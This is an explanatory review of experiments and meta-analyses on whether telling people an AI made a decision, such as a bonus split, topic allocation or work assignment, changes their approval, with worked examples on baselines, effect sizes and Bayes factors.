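# How disclosing that an AI made a decision changes whether people accept it

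## What changes when people learn that an AI made a decision?

People sometimes judge the same decision differently once they learn that an artificial intelligence (AI) system made it. The *disclosure effect* is the size of that change in approval. Psychologists, economists and management scholars have looked for it in decisions about pay, hiring, university courses, loans and prison sentences.

Suppose Anna and Ben work in different branches of the same company. Each finishes a project with a partner and receives €400 of a €1,000 bonus, while the partner receives €600. Anna is told that her manager divided the money, and Ben is told that an AI system did. If Ben is less satisfied than Anna, the size of his share can't be the reason.

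A single pair proves little, since Ben may be harder to please. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to large groups and give each group a different message. Such a study, called a *label experiment*, holds the decision fixed and varies only its stated author. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, ran one with 329 students in 39 university courses. The same matching algorithm assigned presentation and project topics in every course, but some lecturers said they would assign the topics themselves and others said an AI would. Lecturers who said they would do it themselves paused the class for two or three minutes so that students would believe them. The students were the *decision subjects*, the people whose money, job, place or liberty a decision affects.

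Outside such experiments, when a company brings in an AI, the decisions themselves usually change along with who makes them. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated these effects in a field experiment with 265 employees of a financial services company. They randomly assigned whether each employee's performance feedback came from an AI or a manager and, separately, which of the two the employee was told it came from. AI-generated feedback raised job performance by 12.9% compared with managers' feedback. Being told that the feedback came from an AI lowered performance by 5.4% compared with being told it came from a manager, regardless of the actual source. Tong and colleagues call this loss the disclosure effect. It concerns how well employees worked, not whether they approved of the feedback.

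### Four kinds of acceptance

"Acceptance" covers at least four things: choosing a decision-maker beforehand, rating the decision afterwards, complying with it or contesting it, and agreeing that the decision-maker had the right to decide. The same person could favour the AI on one of these and not on another.

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found that people more often chose an algorithm than a human to make a decision, but rated the human's decisions slightly higher. They compare their experiment to a manager dividing a team bonus. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence-test puzzle. They were then paired, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The human was an uninvolved third person who was paid a flat fee and told only to make a fair decision. The algorithm based its decisions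 on what 506 survey respondents considered a fair split. Participants picked the algorithm in about 64% of choices. But when they later saw the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher, on seven-point scales, for both fairness and satisfaction. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen made no difference to their ratings.

The quarter-point difference calls for some caution because the algorithm and the humans made different decisions, rather than the same decisions under different labels. The algorithm followed no consistent principle of fairness in 13% of its decisions, compared with 3% for the humans, and Chugunova and Luhan had to correct for this statistically. This problem doesn't affect the participants' choices, which they made before seeing any result.

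A majority preference for the algorithm in one setting does not carry over to others. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants judged how acceptable human and automated decision-makers were in several scenarios. They preferred the human by a wide margin for mortgages and job applications, and by a narrow margin for prison sentences.

Ratings given after a decision mix several judgements. *Distributive fairness* is the fairness of who gets what. Ben may think a 400–600 split unfair because he did half the work. *Procedural fairness* is the fairness of how the decision was reached. Ben may object that the AI didn't take his overtime into account, even if the split is right. *Outcome favourability* is how good the result is for the person judging it. €600 would have suited Ben better than €400 whether or not he deserved it. If researchers ask only "was this fair?",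 the answer may reflect any of the three. As a precaution, they can ask before the result as well as after it. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were told that an AI manager would award a bonus to the best player, though the researchers picked the winner at random. Participants rated AI managers on fairness and competence before the task and again after the award, so the researchers could compare the opinions people already held with those they formed on winning or losing.

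People who rate AI decisions poorly do not necessarily act on that view. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, a RAND survey experiment, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed US respondents decisions about employment and unemployment that differed only in whether a human or an algorithm had made them. Respondents judged algorithmic decision-making to be more unfair, more error-prone and less transparent, but they were only slightly more willing to take legal action over a problematic decision if an algorithm had made it. Tong and colleagues measured work people actually did, whereas this survey recorded what people said they would do, and someone who says they would complain may never do so.

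Finally, Ben may be satisfied with his €400 and still deny that software has any right to set his pay. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a decision-maker is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, measured it with vignettes, short descriptions of a decision whose details vary from one respondent to the next. *Normative legitimacy* is the actual entitlement to decide, whatever anyone believes. If authority over bonuses comes from the company's pay agreement, and the agreement gives it only to a named manager, then the AI lacks normative legitimacy even if every employee is happy with it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises much research on fair machine learning for proposing statistical tests of whether a power is used fairly without asking whether anyone should confer that power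 at all.

### Told "a human" or told nothing

Anna was told that a manager had decided her bonus, but most employees who receive a bonus aren't told who decided it. Most experiments compare people told that an AI made a decision with people told that a human did. A disclosure rule affects people who would otherwise be told nothing, so its effect should be measured by comparing people told that an AI decided with people told nothing.

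The measured effect of disclosure depends on the baseline. Suppose that 60% of employees approve of the 400–600 split when told nothing, 62% when told that a human made it, and 55% when told that an AI did. Disclosing the AI's role then lowers approval by 7 percentage points compared with saying a human decided, and by 5 points compared with saying nothing. An employer who wants to know how much a new disclosure rule will lower approval needs the 5-point figure, while a researcher comparing attitudes toward AIs and managers needs the 7-point figure.

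Why would silence come out so close to "a human"? Probably because people who hear nothing fill in the author for themselves, and many fill in a person. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, offer a simple model of judgement under uncertainty that fits the case. If *p* is the chance that people give to an AI author, then

approval when told nothing = (1 − *p*) × approval when told "human" + *p* × approval when told "AI".

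With the invented figures, 60 = 62 − 7*p*, so *p* is about 29%. The model also shows how the cost of disclosure would move if people's guesses changed while their opinion of AIs stayed put:

| Chance of an AI author that people assume when told nothing | Approval when told nothing | Change on learning of the AI | "AI" compared with "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | −7 points | −7 points |
| 29% | 60% | −5 points | −7 points |
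| 50% | 58.5% | −3.5 points | −7 points |
| 100% | 55% | 0 points | −7 points |

Zhu and Molnar tested what people assume about who wrote a message in an experiment with 647 US participants in late 2024. Everyone read an email from a sender named Alex, such as a job application or a thank-you note, and then rated Alex's character. On a standardised scale, Alex scored 0.39 with readers who were told that Alex had written every word, 0.43 with readers who were told nothing, and −0.94 with readers who were told that an AI had written the whole message. Zhu and Molnar report the differences between groups as an *effect size d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). For example, if Anna's group rates the bonus 5.0 on average, Ben's group rates it 4.5, and the standard deviation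 is 1.0, then *d* is 0.5. In the experiment, *d* was 1.69 between the "AI" and "human" groups, 1.76 between the "AI" group and the group told nothing, and 0.07 between the "human" group and the group told nothing, which is too small to tell from chance.

So readers who were told nothing behaved as though *p* were zero, although 46% of the participants had themselves used such tools for messages in the previous two weeks. A fourth group was told that either a person or an AI might have written the message. Their average of 0.13 implies a *p* of about 19%. Raising the possibility made people more critical, so "told nothing" and "told that it could be either" are different baselines too. We should not assume that the very large values of *d* apply to bonuses or loans, because an AI-written thank-you note reflects on the sender's sincerity, whereas a bonus decision seldom expresses anyone's feelings.

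In other experiments, disclosing AI authorship had little or no measurable effect compared with saying nothing. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023), 1,203 participants rated advertisements and campaign messages by professional writers, by ChatGPT-4 or by the two together. Telling participants that ChatGPT-4 wrote a text made no detectable difference to its ratings, but telling them that a human expert wrote a text raised its ratings. Comparing only these two disclosures would have wrongly suggested that disclosing AI authorship lowered ratings. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages were about equally persuasive with an AI label, a human label or no label. The effect of disclosing AI involvement rather than saying nothing can't be inferred from a comparison of AI and human labels, so it has to be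 measured directly for the kind of decision in question.

A disclosure rule also changes what people infer when there is no notice. If employees trust that every AI-made bonus decision carries a notice, they will assume a manager made any decision without one, and in the invented example approval of that decision would rise from 60% to 62%. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier research found a similar effect with online content, where items without a warning gain credibility when others carry one, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with identical Airbnb host profiles, in which the words "written by AI" lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles.

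People's guesses about who made a decision may also depend on whether they like the result. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), viewers of unlabelled artworks tended to credit the works they liked to people, whatever the true source. This would need to be tested for bonuses, but if the same pattern holds, satisfied employees would have the most to lose from disclosure, because they had pictured a thoughtful manager making the decision.

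### Aversion and appreciation

Two older terms describe the direction of people's reactions. *Algorithm aversion* means that people rely on an algorithm or AI less, or approve of it less, than they would a human whose output is no better. Ben's group shows it if 62% of Anna's group approve of a split and 55% of Ben's group approve of the same split. *Algorithm appreciation* means that people rely on an algorithm or AI more, or approve of it more, than they would a human whose output is the same, as when they follow a sales forecast more closely because they believe a computer produced it. Early experiments found both, and MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) traces the two ideas to influential papers of 2015 and 2019.

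Both definitions compare an AI with a human, so neither covers how people's views change when they are told that an AI was involved rather than told nothing. Zhang and Gosline use "aversion" more narrowly, to mean that people think less of something when they know an AI produced it than when they know nothing about its author. They found no aversion in this sense. In this report, "aversion" doesn't imply that the judgement is irrational. Ben may have good reasons for wanting a person to set his pay.

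### Disclosure rules and alignment research

The choice of baseline matters in practice wherever a law or company policy requires people to be told that an AI was involved. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) cites texts on AI labelling from the European Union, China and the US Congress. According to *Beauty Is Human*, such requirements, including the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act, are usually justified by the need to prevent deception. Preventing deception can be worth a loss of approval, but lawmakers and employers should know how large the loss is and whether anything can reduce it. Tong and colleagues accept that employees have a right to know when machines monitor them. Because disclosure lowered performance in their experiment, they propose pairing it with information about how the AI works and support such as retraining.

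The same difficulty arises in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or ought to want. Some of this research treats people's approval of what a system does as evidence that it is aligned. *Blind approval* comes from people who do not know whether a human or an AI is the author, and *informed approval* comes from people who know the true author. In the invented example, the AI's split gets 60% blind approval and 55% informed approval.

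That gap can reverse a comparison. Suppose a manager proposes a rival split, which 57% of people approve of when they don't know who proposed it, and naming the manager adds the same 2 points as before. The AI's split wins by 60% to 57% in a blind test, but the same split loses by 55% to 59% once people know who proposed each one. A researcher who reported only the blind result would conclude that people prefer the AI's split. A company that then used the AI and told its employees would find them asking for the manager's split instead.

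## Do people judge the same allocation differently when told an AI made it?

The experiments closest to Anna and Ben's case had different results. People rated an AI's decisions slightly lower than a human's in an experiment on redistributing earnings, about the same in one on course topics, and much higher in one on warehouse work. In another experiment, onlookers could pay to overrule a division of money, and they overruled an AI no more often than a human.

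All four experiments compare reactions to an allocation attributed to an AI with reactions to one attributed to a human. None included a group told nothing about who made the allocation, so the results can't predict the effect of a disclosure rule.

### Dividing money between two people

It is hard to hold an allocation fixed while changing who made it. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, most participants chose the algorithm and then rated the human's decisions slightly higher, but the algorithm and the humans divided the money differently. Players held three kinds of token, which came from luck, effort and talent. The decision-maker could leave each kind as it was, share it equally or give it all to one player.

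Chugunova and Luhan checked every decision against four principles of fairness. An egalitarian splits all earnings equally, and a libertarian leaves them with the person who earned them. A meritocrat shares out only the earnings that came from luck. A choice egalitarian also shares out earnings that came from talent, because people don't choose their talents.

The algorithm sometimes produced mixtures that fit none of these principles, because it made a separate random draw for each kind of token. For example, when one player had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48% of the survey respondents whose choices the algorithm was based on left the tokens alone and 21.94% split them equally, so the algorithm chose each option with the same probability. It could therefore redistribute the tokens players had earned by effort while leaving their coin-toss winnings untouched.

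Participants disliked decisions that followed no principle far more than they disliked algorithms. They rated such decisions 0.78 points lower on satisfaction and 1.38 points lower on fairness, and the drop did not detectably depend on who had made the decision. In their 2022 working paper, Chugunova and Luhan quote a participant who gained from such a decision and still considered it unfair to the other player. Participants were more tolerant of decisions that followed a principle they didn't share, and did not rate them detectably less fair.

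A simple comparison of average ratings would therefore mix the effect of the algorithm's erratic decisions with the effect of its being an algorithm. To separate the two, Chugunova and Luhan used a regression to compare each participant's ratings of human and algorithmic decisions. The regression held constant the tokens the participant gained or lost, the remaining gap between the two players and whether the decision followed a principle. The quarter-point advantage of human decisions comes from this analysis, which found a difference of 0.248 points for satisfaction and 0.241 points for fairness.

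The fairness estimate is uncertain. Its standard error, a measure of how much chance could have moved it, is 0.123, so the true advantage could plausibly lie anywhere between zero and half a point. Chugunova and Luhan also ran a pooled analysis that added 134 participants who had no choice of decision-maker. In that analysis, the human advantage fell to 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness, and the fairness difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The working paper's summary therefore reported that participants found the two kinds of decision equally fair but were less satisfied with the AI's. The published article reports a human advantage on both measures.

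A regression can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured. The human decision-makers chose equal splits of the tokens more often than the survey respondents whose answers the algorithm was based on, and only 20 people made all the human decisions in the main comparison. If those 20 happened to decide sensibly in ways the regression didn't capture, the estimated benefit of the "human" label would include the effect of their better decisions.

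Chugunova and Luhan also let participants choose the decision-maker in that comparison instead of assigning one at random. Players who had out-earned their partner on the effort or talent task were more likely to choose a human, so human decisions applied more often to people who started ahead.

The human advantage may also depend on the result. Participants who lost no tokens overall were 0.37 points more satisfied when a human made the decision, but those who lost tokens showed no such difference. Chugunova and Luhan call this evidence only suggestive, and the pooled analysis did not confirm the pattern. If it held for bonuses, Ben would resent a poor bonus from an AI no more than one from a manager, but a colleague with a generous bonus would enjoy it less if it came from an AI.

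Showing people the same list of possible divisions twice, once attributed to a human and once to an AI, is a cleaner way to hold the division fixed. Paoli (2025), in *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions*, registered such an experiment with 300 US participants. Workers did a paid task, and Paoli then paired them at random. One worker in each pair received an extra reward, either for performing better or by a random draw. Either a human or OpenAI's language model ChatGPT-4.1 then decided whether to redistribute the money.

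The 300 participants acted as reviewers. Each judged four final splits (6–0, 5–1, 4–2 and 3–3), once as a human's decision and once as an AI's, without being told whether the extra reward had come from merit or luck. They could accept each split, or pay a small fee to find out and then change it. They knew that one randomly selected decision would take effect.

Reviewers intervened 32.6% of the time and were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule the human. Paoli (2026) reports this in the registration of a follow-up study, *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*.

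Paying to overrule a decision is stronger evidence of disapproval than giving it a low rating. But a reviewer who mildly dislikes AI decisions may not pay the fee, and the experiment would then miss that dislike. The reviewers were also onlookers who could lose the fee but didn't have to live on the split, whereas Ben has to live on his €400.

A reviewer can infer different things from the same split depending on who made it. A meritocrat considers 6–0 fair if the winner performed better and unfair if the winner was lucky. Suppose a reviewer expects a human to leave 6–0 in place only when the winner earned it, but doesn't know what an AI would do. That reviewer has a reason to check the AI's split more closely, even if they aren't biased against AIs.

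Paoli calls this the black-box effect and distinguishes it from intrinsic AI aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's judgement even when nothing about the case is uncertain. To tell them apart, he asked reviewers how likely it was that the reward had come from merit. Their beliefs about how the AI decided did not affect whether they intervened.

In the follow-up, reviewers learn whether merit or luck produced the inequality, and they can then pay $0.30 to switch a 4–0 split to 2–2 or the reverse. If a reviewer corrects an unfair split attributed to one decision-maker but tolerates the same split attributed to the other, missing information can't be the reason. Paoli planned to collect these decisions between late August and mid-September 2026, and the registry entry lists no results.

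### Handing out topics and work

Esch and colleagues came closest to a field test with identical allocations, since the same matching algorithm assigned topics in all 39 of their university courses. They randomly assigned each course to one of two explanations. In 20 courses, the lecturer told students that an AI had assigned the topics, and in the other 19, the lecturer claimed to have done it. About half the lecturers in each group also told students that the process was fair. Esch and colleagues expected students to prefer the lecturer to the AI.

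The average fairness rating was almost the same when the lecturer credited an AI (3.71 on a scale from 1 to 5) as when the lecturer claimed the decision (3.78). These averages combine the courses with and without the fairness message.

A small difference like this could mean that the label doesn't matter, or that the experiment was too small to show that it does. An ordinary significance test can't distinguish these possibilities, so Esch and colleagues calculated *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

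Bayes factor = probability of the data if the label matters ÷ probability of the data if the label makes no difference.

A Bayes factor of 1 means the data are equally probable under both hypotheses. For fairness it was 0.19, so the data were about five times as probable if the label made no difference as if it made one. A reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the chance that the label matters at about 16%. The Bayes factors for trust, satisfaction and outrage were 0.27, 0.18 and 0.25.

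Esch and colleagues treated values below about a third as conclusive evidence against an effect, and collected data for four semesters until the results on all their main measures were conclusive by their standard. Odds of four or five to one are weaker evidence than "conclusive" suggests. The values also depend on how large an effect the researchers assume the label would have if it mattered, and a very small effect is hard to tell from none.

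The overall figure makes the results for trust look clearer than they are. In courses where lecturers said nothing about fairness, trust averaged 3.72 when they credited the allocation to an AI and 4.13 when they credited it to themselves, a *d* of about 0.36. In courses where lecturers called the process fair, the averages were 3.98 and 4.02. Calling the process fair may have prevented a loss of trust, or the pattern may be due to chance in which courses ended up in which group. The Bayes factor for this pattern was 0.49, which Esch and colleagues class as inconclusive. The question matters in practice because a notice stating only that an AI made the decision doesn't tell people the process was fair.

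Some features of the experiment could have hidden an effect. Students in every course entered their preferences into the same online tool, so even those who believed the lecturer had allocated the topics knew that software was involved. Esch and colleagues do not list a question asking students who they thought had allocated the topics. The lecturers, some of whom came from a university group interested in using AI for teaching, knew which explanation they were giving students. Esch and colleagues did exclude 186 students who had already taken part in an earlier course and would have known about the deception.

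The warehouse experiment, run for 15 days with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found a large effect in the AI's favour (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022, *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*). Workers there collect products from shelves by following "pick lists". Half received their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and half from a human distributor. The researchers used the same rule to assign the lists in both groups.

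Workers who received their lists from an algorithm rated the assignments as fairer, by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations, and worked 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently than those who received lists from a person. The gains lasted beyond the first day, so novelty alone doesn't explain them. Bai and colleagues found similar results in a second field experiment with different workers, and US participants in online experiments also considered algorithmic assignment fairer.

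The workers did not know the experiment's purpose. According to Olin Blog (2021), the human distributor secretly followed the algorithm's assignments, and the researchers recorded 4,486 pick lists and 108 daily questionnaires. The productivity figures are therefore based on many more observations than the fairness ratings, though both come from the same 50 workers in the main experiment. As a rough estimate, with 25 workers in each group, the result is consistent with a true fairness advantage of about 0.4 to 1.6 standard deviations.

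The two groups in the warehouse differed in how they received their lists, as well as in who was named as the decision-maker. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* explains that one group scanned a barcode to see their next list, while the other took it from a manager's hand. Before the experiment, workers had picked up a printed list from a pile on a table. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from having to get each list from a manager, whatever the worker believed about who chose it. The online experiments can't fully settle this, because they described the same two ways of receiving lists.

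At the financial services company that Tong and colleagues studied, employees performed 5.4% worse when they believed that their feedback came from an AI rather than a manager. In the warehouse, workers performed at least 15% better when they believed that an algorithm rather than a person had assigned their work. Both experiments measured real output in real workplaces. But pick lists are interchangeable, whereas feedback concerns an individual's performance, and employees may want it from someone who knows their work.

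Workers' suspicion of favouritism is one likely reason for the warehouse result. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that some lists involve heavier items or longer walks, and that workers worry about who gets them. UCLA Anderson Review reports that productivity rose most among workers who cared most about fairness.

Chugunova and Luhan tested whether people prefer an algorithm when a human decision-maker could play favourites, and found little evidence that they do. All participants had said which of two paintings they preferred. In some sessions, the players and the human decision-maker learned one another's preferences, which gave the human a basis for favouring a player with the same taste. Participants chose the algorithm in 63.9% of cases with this information and 63.3% without it. They did notice the risk, since they rated the decisions about a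 third of a point lower when preferences were public. A shared taste in paintings may be too weak a bond to make people choose an algorithm, whereas warehouse workers know who their manager's friends are.

### The result often counts for more than the author

People tend to think better of a decision that goes their way, whether a human or an AI made it. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, losing tokens overall lowered satisfaction by 0.52 points and fairness ratings by 0.90 points. The drop in fairness ratings was almost four times the estimated advantage of a human decision-maker.

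They also varied how favourable the outcome was while keeping the division and the decision-maker the same. Participants first rated each division without knowing how much the tokens were worth. Then they learned the exchange rates, which varied from 1 to 6 cents per token, and rated one of the divisions again. The more money the division turned out to bring them, the more they raised their ratings of satisfaction and fairness.

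In the course experiment too, the evidence for an effect on perceived fairness was far stronger for outcome favourability (a Bayes factor of about 5 × 10⁴²) than for the label (0.19). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence that an effect exists, and it depends partly on the amount of data, so these figures don't show how many times larger one effect is than the other.

The course result is also hard to interpret because Esch and colleagues did not control which students got a good topic. They asked students afterwards how favourable the allocation had been, and students who were annoyed with the process may have rated it lower. The allocation could have affected how students saw the process, and their view of the process could also have affected how they rated the allocation.

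In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) solved this by assigning the results at random. They asked 929 people in Germany to imagine that an AI was allocating work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants stated their preferences, waited while the system supposedly processed a group of 40 people, and then learned whether they got what they wanted. Each participant received their preferred option in two of the four scenarios.

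A favourable result raised every rating. Participants considered the allocation fairer, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated the AI's procedure as fairer, although the result gave them no new information about how the AI had reached it. Participants who saw a task as mechanical rated the AI higher than those who saw it as a human task. The study had no human decision-maker for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI label itself affected any of these ratings.

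Esch and colleagues conclude from the course experiment that universities could use AI for such tasks without fearing students' reactions, and that a better algorithm might increase satisfaction by giving more students the topics they want. The point about satisfaction holds where preferences differ. If Anna wants to present on memory and Ben on perception, a good match pleases both. But if they are sharing a €1,000 bonus pool, both want more of the same money, and no algorithm can give each of them €600.

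### What the null results can exclude

A finding of no difference is weak evidence if the experiment was unlikely to detect one. Its interpretation also depends on who judged, what they stood to lose and whether they really judged the same thing.

| Experiment | Who judged | What they had at stake | Was the allocation the same? | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chugunova and Luhan | People whose earnings changed | Several euros | No, adjusted by regression | About 0.25 points lower for satisfaction and fairness (scale of 1 to 7) |
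| Esch and colleagues, course topics | Students who received a topic | A presentation or project topic | Yes, same algorithm | No difference detected |
| Paoli, 2025 experiment | Onlookers | A small fee | Yes, same list of splits | No more likely to be overruled |
| Bai and colleagues | Warehouse workers | Effort, at fixed hourly pay | Same rule, but different delivery | Fairness 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations higher |

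The course result is compatible with Chugunova and Luhan's, though the two may look contradictory. A rough calculation from the course averages puts the AI's fairness score between 0.3 points below the lecturers' and 0.15 points above it. The true range is probably a little different, because this calculation ignores the grouping of students into courses and the adjustment for outcome favourability.

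Chugunova and Luhan estimated a loss of a quarter of a point, which is about 4% of the distance from 1 to 7 on their scale. The same share of a five-point scale is 0.17 points, well within the range that the course experiment leaves open. So Esch and colleagues can rule out a large loss of perceived fairness in their setting, but not a loss of the size that Chugunova and Luhan estimated. They can also rule out a gain as large as the warehouse workers reported, which suggests that the settings really differ.

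For Paoli's 2025 experiment, the calculation takes a few more steps. One planned comparison was between 150 reviewers who saw the AI's splits first and 150 who saw the human's first. Before collecting any data, Paoli calculated that this comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The later registration supplies the numbers needed to turn this into percentage points. With an intervention rate of 32.6%, the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no decision is

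√(0.326 × 0.674) ≈ 0.47.

Each reviewer made four such decisions per decision-maker, and the correlation between one reviewer's decisions was 0.169. The standard deviation of a reviewer's average is therefore

0.47 × √((1 + 3 × 0.169) ÷ 4) ≈ 0.29.

Multiplying 0.29 by 0.35 gives a difference of about 10 percentage points. Suppose reviewers actually overruled humans 33% of the time and AIs 40%, a 7-point gap like the one between Anna's and Ben's groups. This comparison would have failed to detect that gap about half the time.

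Comparing each reviewer's decisions about the AI with the same reviewer's decisions about the human can detect smaller differences than comparing separate groups. Paoli estimates that the follow-up, which has as many reviewers and decisions as the 2025 experiment, can reliably detect a difference of 4.9 points within reviewers and 9.3 points between groups. The 2025 experiment would therefore probably have shown a 7-point gap as well, but a gap of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected. However, reviewers who judge the same splits under both names can see what the researcher is varying and may try to be consistent.

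An average effect of zero can also result from strong reactions that cancel out. If half the students in a course had preferred an AI and the other half had resented it equally, the average would not have changed. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure students' attitudes to AI decisions or their experience with them. A university that relied on the average alone might be surprised by complaints from students who resented the AI.

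A null result also can't be assumed to hold when more is at stake. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement among studies of AI managers to the difficulty of simulating them realistically in a laboratory. Participants in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment earned an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes, and the worst that could happen to Esch and colleagues' students was getting a dull presentation topic. Esch and colleagues suggest testing very unfavourable outcomes, where the decision-maker might matter. Someone who has lost a job or been refused a mortgage has much more reason to ask who decided, and none of these experiments put people in that position.

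## Across all the studies, does an AI label lower approval or raise it?

On average, people respond slightly less favorably to an AI than to a human. That average comes from hundreds of experiments, most of them about advice, forecasts and services, because few experiments hold an allocation fixed. Responses vary widely by task, and people prefer the AI for some tasks but clearly prefer the human for others.

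### Two findings that named the field

*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports a series of experiments in which participants bet money on forecasts, such as how well business students had done. They chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, who in some experiments was the participant. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make several forecasts and saw how far off each one was. They then bet on the model less often than participants who hadn't watched it, even if they had also seen it beat the human.

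Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise it after reading some advice. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The usual measure of this movement is

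weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If Anna first guesses 70 kg, reads advice of 80 kg and settles on 74 kg, her weight of advice is 0.4. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1.

These findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues showed their participants no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also had to give up the model entirely if they bet on the human, while Logg's could move their estimates partway toward the algorithm's. A sales manager could therefore rely on an algorithm's first forecast and stop using the algorithm after one bad quarter.

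Feedback had a similar effect in a later experiment, *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025). Participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, but the gap narrowed when they could see how their investments were doing along the way.

Only Logg and colleagues tested the effect of the label alone, since the model and the human in the 2015 experiments also made different forecasts. Neither team studied people who were themselves the subject of a decision.

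### The pooled estimates

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) is a *meta-analysis*, a study that combines the effect sizes of many experiments into one estimate. It covers two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people. The average effect size (*d*) was −0.21, meaning that on average people responded worse to the AI.

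*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) similarly found a small reluctance to accept AI, based on 287 effect sizes covering more than 119,000 people. It defines acceptance broadly, as any positive response to an AI that takes a human's place in a task, from feeling comfortable with it to using it.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to find out when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred the AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and thought the decision did not require *personalization*, meaning treatment fitted to the individual (*d* = 0.27, 95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases they preferred the human (*d* = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

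The agreement between these meta-analyses is weaker support than it looks, because they draw on the same literature and probably share many experiments.

To put *d* in plainer terms, pick one person at random from those told "AI" and one from those told "human". How often does the person told "AI" give the higher rating? Suppose that ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and use that standard deviation as the unit. The difference between the two people's ratings then also follows a bell curve. Its average is *d*, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two ratings add up (1 + 1 = 2). So

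chance that the person told "AI" gives the higher rating = Φ(*d* ÷ √2),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For *d* = −0.21, the calculation is Φ(−0.15) ≈ 0.44. A label that made no difference would give 50%.

The same bell curves can also give approval rates. Suppose, as in the invented bonus example, that 62% of people approve of a decision when told a human made it, and that people approve when their rating passes a fixed threshold. Shifting everyone's rating by *d* then changes the percentage who approve.

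| Estimate | *d* | Person told "AI" gives the higher rating | Approval when told "AI", if 62% approve when told "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, AI more capable and personalization unnecessary | 0.27 | 58% | 72% |
| Zehnle and colleagues, overall average | −0.21 | 44% | 54% |
| Qin and colleagues, all other cases | −0.50 | 36% | 42% |

By this conversion, the 7-point gap between Anna's and Ben's groups is a *d* of about −0.18, close to the overall average. A *d* of −0.50 would lower approval by 20 points, enough to turn a clear majority into a minority.

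The confidence intervals show only how precisely Qin and colleagues know the averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also gives 80% prediction intervals, which show how far a single new study may lie from the average and should contain the true effect in about eight out of ten new studies. With eight outliers removed, the interval for the tasks most favourable to AI runs from −0.14 to 0.67. Because this interval extends below zero, some researchers should expect to find people preferring the human even on these tasks.

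The supplement also splits up the cases in which people prefer humans. When AI seemed capable but people wanted personal treatment, they still preferred humans, with an average effect of −0.43 and a prediction interval from −0.67 to −0.19. But this result comes from only 27 effect sizes, and when Qin and colleagues split "high" from "low" at the median, the interval widened to include zero (−0.88 to 0.15).

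### Why the estimates vary

According to Qin and colleagues, the type of task matters most. MIT's examples are fraud detection and sorting large datasets, where people tend to favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses, where they resist it. Qin and colleagues also tested the simpler explanation that people trust AI with analytical tasks and humans with emotional ones. They had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each of 93 decision contexts was. Neither rating predicted when people would prefer AI, whether the researchers used the two together or combined one of them with capability or personalization.

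Higher stakes seem to make people more wary. In a laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026) found that people became less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was especially important, even though they could see that it outperformed a human expert. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management. If the same is true of people who are subject to a decision, the low-stakes allocation experiments understate the reaction to more serious decisions.

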